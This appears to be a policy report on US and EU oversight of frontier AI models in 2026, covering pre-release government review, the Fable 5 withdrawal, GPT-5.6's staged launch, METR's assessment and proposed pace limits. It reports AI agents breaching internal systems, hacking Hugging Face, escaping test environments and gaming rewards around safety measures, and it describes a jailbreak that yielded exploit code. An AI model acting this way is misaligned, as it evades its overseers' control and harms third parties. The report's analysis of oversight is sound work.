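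Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the review. They had to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others, but the wording leaves unclear whether the determination means setting the threshold, designating each model, or both.

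The agencies also had to design a framework for working with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure. Elsewhere, the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that should get help, including covered models where appropriate.

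Under the order, the 30 days run up to the model's release to trusted partners, which can come before its public release. News reports often describe them as running up to the public release. If officials used all 30 days and the partners then had exclusive access for two weeks, the public would wait about six weeks.

The order doesn't settle what happens after the tests. The benchmark determines which models officials review, but not which are safe to release, and the order sets no pass mark, minimum testing time or penalty for developers that decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order already has one gap, because it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but is poor at hacking.

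Under its final clause, section 3 may not be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3 and leaves their other legal powers unchanged. The order's general provisions also state that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company that thought officials were in effect requiring a licence therefore could not sue on the basis of this clause alone.

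### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations worked with Anthropic for thousands of hours in total to attack Fable 5's safeguards.

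The models were on the market for three days. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

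Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also argued that no developer could release anything new if officials recalled every model with a narrow weakness in its safeguards.

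Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Less capable models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same tasks, and every model it tested could write the exploit code.

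Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that "pretty much nobody" in the industry saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). If Anthropic's tests are right, the withdrawal did little to keep this ability from attackers. Officials may have had a more reasonable concern, that the jailbreak would lead to worse ones, but the letter did not explain this.

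The dispute was hard to resolve partly because the industry had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could discover them. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things without it.

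On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of American organisations, more than 100 according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had more safeguards. This makes sense if officials trusted a hundred known defenders more than the safeguards.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, nearly three weeks after Anthropic had switched them off. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for government research. These promises extended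 almost two years of cooperation on testing, but their timing makes it hard to call them purely voluntary.

### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

OpenAI began showing the White House what its next model could do before Anthropic's withdrawal. In late June, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. Axios reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

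*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Altman's message supports Axios' account that the government approved the companies' participation and was not merely told about it.

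A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results partly support that comparison. On one test of exploiting software flaws, Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But Sol did not produce a complete working attack on Chromium or Firefox browsers under the conditions tested, and OpenAI rated it below its "Critical" level for cyber capability.

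CAISSI, then called CAISI, did more testing during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The framework that the order called for did not exist yet, so officials were improvising. They also went beyond the order's plan by influencing when GPT-5.6 could move from trusted partners to the public. Section 3 gives the government time with a model before trusted partners get it, but doesn't mention the later move to public release.

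Reports in July suggested that the government was making this a standing arrangement. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partner lists of Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. Quartz (2026) adds that a new programme, Gold Eagle, would create a central government body to decide which partners get new models. The order had told developers and the government to choose partners together. CNBC relied on unnamed sources, and the White House said participation was voluntary.

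On 21 July, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). There seems to have been no public dispute over that launch.

### The August framework and the September accord

On 4 August officials took the framework to a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies agreed to it. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are.

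On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Microsoft attended the August meeting but did not sign the accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House presented the accord together with a new executive order, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

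The accord contained four commitments but set no dates for them. The companies agreed on dates with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

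Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Anthropic and OpenAI probably have the least to do under the pledges, since they already have outside evaluators working inside the company. None of the steps with deadlines requires a company to give the government a model, so the accord adds to the review under the June order but does not replace it.

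Much less is publicly known about how officials handled the models released in the autumn. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both came out in November. The public record does not appear to show whether the NSA designated either one as a covered frontier model, how long the government had with it, or whether anyone asked for a limited release. Conner's October list of open questions included whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release, so the framework apparently allows at least some sharing of this kind.

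The silence is odd if cyber capability leads officials to restrict a model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which they held back in June, never passed UK AISI's Zero Energy test, while GPT-6.2 Astra passed it every time. The officials' reasoning in June would therefore have supported a staged release more strongly for GPT-6.2 Astra. They may have finished their review before the launch, as the order intended, or been satisfied with the model's safeguards. They may also have become less willing to intervene. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is true, and each would mean something very different for the next model.

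### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics on both the left and the right say the government runs an unofficial licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, called the review a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began. Conner makes a longer case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together amount to one because the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten every other developer.

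After reports of a green light for GPT-5.6, a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official also pointed to the order's clause against licensing.

The table compares the usual features of a licence with the order and with what happened in June and July.

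| Feature of a licence | In Executive Order 14409 | In June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer needs permission before release | No, the order rules this out | OpenAI waited for a reported "green light"; the White House denies giving one |
| Officials decide who may use the product | Developers and officials choose early partners together | Officials approved about 20 customers for GPT-5.6 and a limited set for Mythos 5 |
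| The applicant knows what standard to meet | A classified threshold triggers the review, with no standard for passing it | No known standard |
| Officials can stop someone who goes ahead anyway | Not under this order | The Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market |

No rule obliged OpenAI to wait, as the White House says. The White House's denial concerned OpenAI and would be much harder to defend for Anthropic, which was under a binding order and needed the government's approval to bring Mythos 5 back. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after that order, and it is difficult to refuse a request from a government that has just shut down a rival's product. Axios also reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it.

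"De facto licensing" is a fair description of how the government treated the two companies in June and July, but it remains unproven for the months since August. A company would have to release a covered model against officials' wishes to show whether the review is voluntary, and none is known to have tried.

The June system was worse for developers than a licence in one respect, its unpredictability. Applicants for an ordinary licence can read the rules and prepare for them, but the Foundation for American Innovation complains that nobody knew the June requirements, apparently including the administration. Testing with the government before launch did not protect Fable 5. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy", made through interventions at individual companies without clear rules. A formal permit system would need a basis in statute, as Just Security argues, but it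 would probably be more predictable.

Conner also worries about favouritism. If officials choose early users in secret, they could give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withhold it from the Democrats, or hold back one developer while letting a competitor release. These examples are hypothetical, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The administration had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, so suspicion of its motives is understandable. But it restricted OpenAI two weeks later, which suggests it was responding at least partly to what the models could do. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, objected to appointees deciding "who's in and who's out" with no law or oversight, a complaint that holds even if every decision so far was made in good faith.

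### What delay gains and what it costs

In April, Claude Mythos Preview identified thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The security case for holding back such a model is that defenders can use it to find and repair flaws before criminals or foreign spies can use it to look for them. The order pairs early access with a clearinghouse, in which agencies and companies coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. Officials also wanted to be sure that companies had adequate safeguards before releasing such models widely.

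OpenAI accepted part of this reasoning. It said it was phasing the release partly because tests can't capture every way someone might use GPT-5.6 or combine it with other tools. But it objected to making government control of access "the long-term default", arguing mainly that the process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

This argument is strong when the approved group is very small, because a head start helps only those who have the model. Around 20 companies had GPT-5.6 during the preview. Thousands of hospitals, banks and software makers had to use older models or rely on those companies to find flaws for them. OpenAI also thought GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, which would mean that a delay hurt defenders more than attackers. Mythos 5 went to more than 100 organisations and is a better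 example of how staged access could work.

Delay can also distort competition. Approved customers can use a better model than their rivals, and smaller developers that don't know the thresholds can't plan around them. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that the restrictions risk slowing American innovation and helping Chinese companies develop and sell competing models abroad. The June directive especially hurt foreign sales because it showed overseas customers that they could suddenly lose access to an American model.

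The length of the delay matters a great deal. Thirteen days probably did OpenAI little harm, and a defender can repair some serious flaws in that time. Chinese developers seem unlikely to gain much ground in two weeks. The withdrawal of Fable 5 was more harmful because customers had already begun to rely on the model and had no warning. This favours a short review before launch with a fixed end date, which is close to what the order describes, over sudden action afterwards. Officials would still need a way to act on serious dangers discovered after release, which requires an agreed way to judge how serious they are.

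### Who runs the review

No single agency was clearly in charge in the summer. The order gives the NSA's director the decision on covered models and makes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for the framework. In June, however, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic, two White House offices approached OpenAI, and CAISSI did the testing. Since the autumn, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has also dealt with the companies over the accord. A developer could satisfy one of these bodies and still face objections from another, which may be why Lutnick wanted to know whether all of them had approved GPT-5.6.

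CAISSI does much of the technical work. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been filling in since. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

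In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who knew of the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

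Critics quoted in the report fear that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions, or that officials could change or play down its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The centre was never as independent as a court or a central bank, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive. But closer ties to the White House would bring its testers closer to the people who decide whether to ask a company to hold back a model, and those people may already have a view on whether it should.

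There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding. Outsiders would have trouble noticing if someone did, because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where the government publishes its crash-test results and sets national standards.

CAISI also depends on the companies it tests. OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to help with the GPT-5.6 tests, and Anthropic has promised to provide the government with staff and a "significant compute allocation". With a budget of $10 million a year, CAISI can hardly refuse such help, and the developers' engineers know their models best. But the testers then rely on a developer for expertise and equipment while they judge its product. A larger budget would therefore do more for their independence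 than changing whom they report to.

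## Oversight before and during development

The American review starts when a model is nearly ready for outsiders, and by then its developer may have used it for months. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心 (2026), reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in tests. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house, in which case a check at release would never happen.

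### What can go wrong before release

Developers save copies of the weights throughout training. A thief who takes a late copy gets most of what the company paid for, without any safeguards the company adds afterwards. A regulator who first sees the model at release is too late to help prevent such a theft, because security has to be in place before training starts. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security.

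A model can also cause harm while the company is still testing it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached internal systems and hacked Hugging Face during testing, and that researchers later discovered agents had built their own message board. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar escapes from test environments. Including UK AISI's accident in July, three developers and a government institute have had incidents. There may be others, since outsiders mostly depend on the companies to disclose them.

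Internal models also help build their successors. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but if even part of this gain is real, the model that officials review at release may already have helped produce a stronger one.

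### Where a regulator could step in

The example company from the earlier comparison of registration rules approves a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 15 May and starts it on 1 September, using 100,000 H100s. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the cluster costs about $4.3 million a day, even when idle.

In a notice before training, the company could tell officials in May how much compute it plans to use, where the chips are and how it will protect the weights. It may also know roughly how strong the model will be overall. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that researchers can use a model's prediction error to forecast its strength after pre-training. Giving notice would not by itself delay training. A 30-day wait for a reply would also cost little in May, but could leave $130 million of computing unused if it began on 1 September.

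The main difficulty is deciding which training runs require a notice. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in early December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, and often much less. The quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would therefore have missed most of these runs. California counts later training towards the same threshold, which may put some of these models above it, and the EU's threshold is ten times lower. Still, the disclosure is the strongest evidence so far that 10²⁶ is too high for a first filter.

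Officials could also ask the developer for a risk plan before the run, describing the dangerous abilities it expects, the tests it will run and the results that would make it stop. Staff can write the plan while the data centre is being prepared, so it need not delay training. But a plan is useful only if someone competent can challenge it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of AI automating research, it agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

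Published plans for dealing with an escaped model are weaker still. Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers' plans. OpenAI's scored highest, with three out of five, mostly because the company had paused work and described the steps it took, according to the design company ZURB. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. A low grade may only mean that the company keeps its plan private. One lawyer's explanation for keeping plans private was that a company could face a deceptive marketing claim if it broke a very specific public promise. Filing the plan confidentially with a regulator would reduce that problem, but the public would have to trust the regulator to read it.

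During training, developers can test the model at set points. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. If the example company's previous model used 10²⁵ FLOP and its methods haven't changed, the tests would fall at 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, around 12 September and 17 October. Pausing training for two days at each test would cost $17 million, about 7% of the run. The company could avoid most of this cost by testing a saved copy while training continues.

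A half-trained model is hard to test, however, because it has learned to predict text but not to carry out tasks. Testers have to give it quick extra training first, and may still underestimate it. Tests at this stage may also miss capabilities the model gains later. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had practically the same prediction error after pre-training, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came from later training. Useful checkpoints would therefore continue through reinforcement learning, where a developer may have no planned end point.

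Developers can choose to stop partway through development. OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, at a "real competitive cost". A month earlier, it had introduced new safety practices for its Astra model because of possible critical cyber risks. Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Each company was judging its own models. Fixed checkpoints wouldn't guarantee that they reached the same decision, but would require both to consider whether to pause at the same stage and show someone the results.

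In the example, approval before internal deployment would come at the end of October, four months before release. Testers would have a nearly finished model and could examine the company's monitoring. This is probably the most valuable checkpoint and the one developers would resent most. If a new model speeds up research by 10%, a month's wait sets the company back about three days, but if it doubles the pace, the wait sets the company back a month.

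The law would also need to define internal deployment, since even testing a model means using it. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains as part of ordinary research and doesn't intend to release, yet staff were using it heavily. A rule that exempts "research" would therefore exempt almost all the internal use that matters. A better rule would require approval before a model can change the company's code, start training runs or work for long periods without supervision, because these permissions are easier to check than a model's official purpose.

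After approval, the company could report regularly on security incidents, how much compute its internal agents use, and how much of its research they do. Such reports take little work and cause no delay, but they can't stop anything by themselves. Outsiders can also check some of these reports. METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could read the models' reasoning, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could publish.

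### The case for a development licence

A development licence would make some of these checkpoints conditions for training a model at all. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an influential case for considering one in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argue that a licence for wide release, like the approval a drug needs before sale, may not be enough, because someone could steal or leak a model before its release, companies use models internally before releasing them, and some models may never be meant for the public. To get a development licence, a company might have to show that it can protect the model's weights, keeps a register of safety incidents and assesses the risks before each large training run.

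They consider licensing appropriate only for the most dangerous activities, where weaker rules seem inadequate, and think it could be too burdensome for the models of 2023. They also worry about its effect on new entrants and suggest subsidies to help small companies comply.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that governments should regulate what people do with AI instead. In his view, a general-purpose model is more like a computer than a drug, so its developer can't guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. He also argued that strict licensing would concentrate power, because the few people with full access to the best models would have a large advantage over everyone else.

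The incidents of 2026 weaken the first objection. Nobody outside OpenAI was misusing its agents when they hacked Hugging Face, so a law on customers' conduct would not have helped. The objection about power looks stronger than it did in 2023. If officials make release difficult but leave internal use alone, companies have a reason to keep their best models for themselves, an outcome people at Anthropic and OpenAI are now debating. A development licence would cover those models but would also give officials control over who may build them. McCandlish's figures raise a practical problem. A licence that applies only above 10²⁶ FLOP could miss frontier models, while a much lower threshold would cover many developers who pose little danger.

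### What existing law reaches

No US federal law requires a licence to train a model, though the SAFE AI Act, now before Congress, would give the government powers over development. California's SB 53 comes closest to regulating internal use. It requires large developers to file summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose and report to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct, including a model evading its developer's control.

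A developer's published safety framework must also explain how it handles the risk that an internal model gets around the company's oversight. These duties apply before release, but the state can't use them to delay a training run or an internal launch, and a quarterly summary may arrive after staff have already used a model for weeks.

Interpretations of the EU AI Act differ on whether it covers a model that never goes on the market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a provider puts a model on the market or into service. The duties for models with systemic risk apply to models on the market. On a narrow reading, a company that only uses a model internally has no such duties.

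Supporters of a broader reading point out that "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for one's own use in the EU. The Act's preamble says the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes unless those processes are essential to providing a product or service to others or affect people's rights. A model that writes the code and generates the training data for the next commercial model could well be essential to a product. Ansari cites a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, which concludes that the Act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how those duties would operate.

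The broader reading makes more sense for a model in heavy daily use than for one in a short experiment. But that reading is easier to apply to AI systems than to models, and a company that uses its model only in California can also argue that the Act doesn't apply. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, officials can't rely on the Act to learn about a model like Model 2.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

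METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn during development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks until 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

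METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. In the published part of its answer, it used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index to compare how quickly scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with the rate since then. The result depends considerably on the method.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
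|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Capability index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Capability index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

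METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

Someone who looked only at public models could easily have missed all this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public scores fit steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Including the internal models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

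Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would mean for Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of the work:

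work needed = (speed-up in methods)²

That gives a four- to ninefold increase in effective research work. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which seems to fit. But the square root is a simplifying assumption, and METR had warned in its review of the February risk report that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

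The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. A company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below that level. But a private version, which METR could read, called it "plausible" that the company had exceeded two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

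METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A regulator with only the public August report would have been about three months behind a reader of the private one.

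Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the assessment, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

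The published figures come from benchmarks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on many of them. The same problem affects METR's tests of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow. METR's estimate is therefore good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, fair evidence that AI is a large part of the reason, and weak evidence about the exact rate.

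### Limiting the pace

If capability is growing faster than developers can learn to control it, they could agree to stop at certain levels until their safety methods catch up. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring those levels by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training. The calculation starts with the model's loss, *L*:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

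Here *N* is the number of tokens in a test text, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. That looks like a small change for such a large difference in ability, so a limit based on this loss would need very precise measurements.

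Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specified milestone. Unlike training compute, loss reflects better methods as well as bigger runs. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred loss to compute alone for this reason, but was unsure that it was exactly the right metric. For example, a Claude model could stay below a compute limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and still reach a loss limit.

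Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss figures. But Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o1 as equals, which supports the first objection. The objection about reinforcement learning may be the most serious, because Kaplan warned that using more of it "may be a more dangerous path". According to Mills, doing so also makes models better at gaming their rewards, sometimes by getting around safety measures.

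The companies' current figures aren't comparable either, because each company measures loss on its own code. A shared test would fix this, but developers could train on it once they had seen it. An outside body could keep the test secret and run it on each company's models, but it would need access to unreleased pre-trained models, which are among the things developers guard most closely.

Kaplan's post also discusses evaluators working inside the companies, whereas neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier. The evaluators could check the results of later training as well as a loss score, which makes Kaplan's version harder to evade. A measure that covers both stages would be better than loss alone, even if it were less exact. Someone would still have to judge whether a company's monitoring had reached the agreed milestone, and there is no formula for that as there is for loss.

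## Legal powers and penalties

If developers agreed to stop at a certain loss or capability score, someone would have to deal with any company that withheld its model or reported a false figure. UK AISI tests models with developers' consent, so developers can legally refuse. The American review that began in June 2026 is also voluntary, at least on paper. The EU has binding powers, and the AI Act sets out how officials can use them.

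### From a request to a fine in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, Article 91 has let the Commission demand the technical documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Before sending it, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, in which the two sides can settle the matter informally.

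Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts and demand access through an API (the interface other software uses to reach the model) or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The article doesn't mention versions of the model without safeguards or fine-tuning, so officials would have to argue that these are appropriate in each case.

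Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for developers with a turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies whether a developer breaks its safety duties, ignores a request for information, answers one falsely, refuses access to its model or disobeys an order, as long as it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must hear the developer before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

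For a company with a turnover of $5 billion, the maximum fine is $150 million. That is less than the $250 million cost of renting the chips for the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example, so a developer with a serious problem to hide might prefer the fine to an evaluation. Losing the European market would do the developer more harm. The Act requires an evaluation before the Commission can order a developer to reduce risk, but not before it can order a model to be restricted or withdrawn. The Commission could therefore arguably restrict a model because its developer refused access, though it would have to convince the court that this was proportionate.

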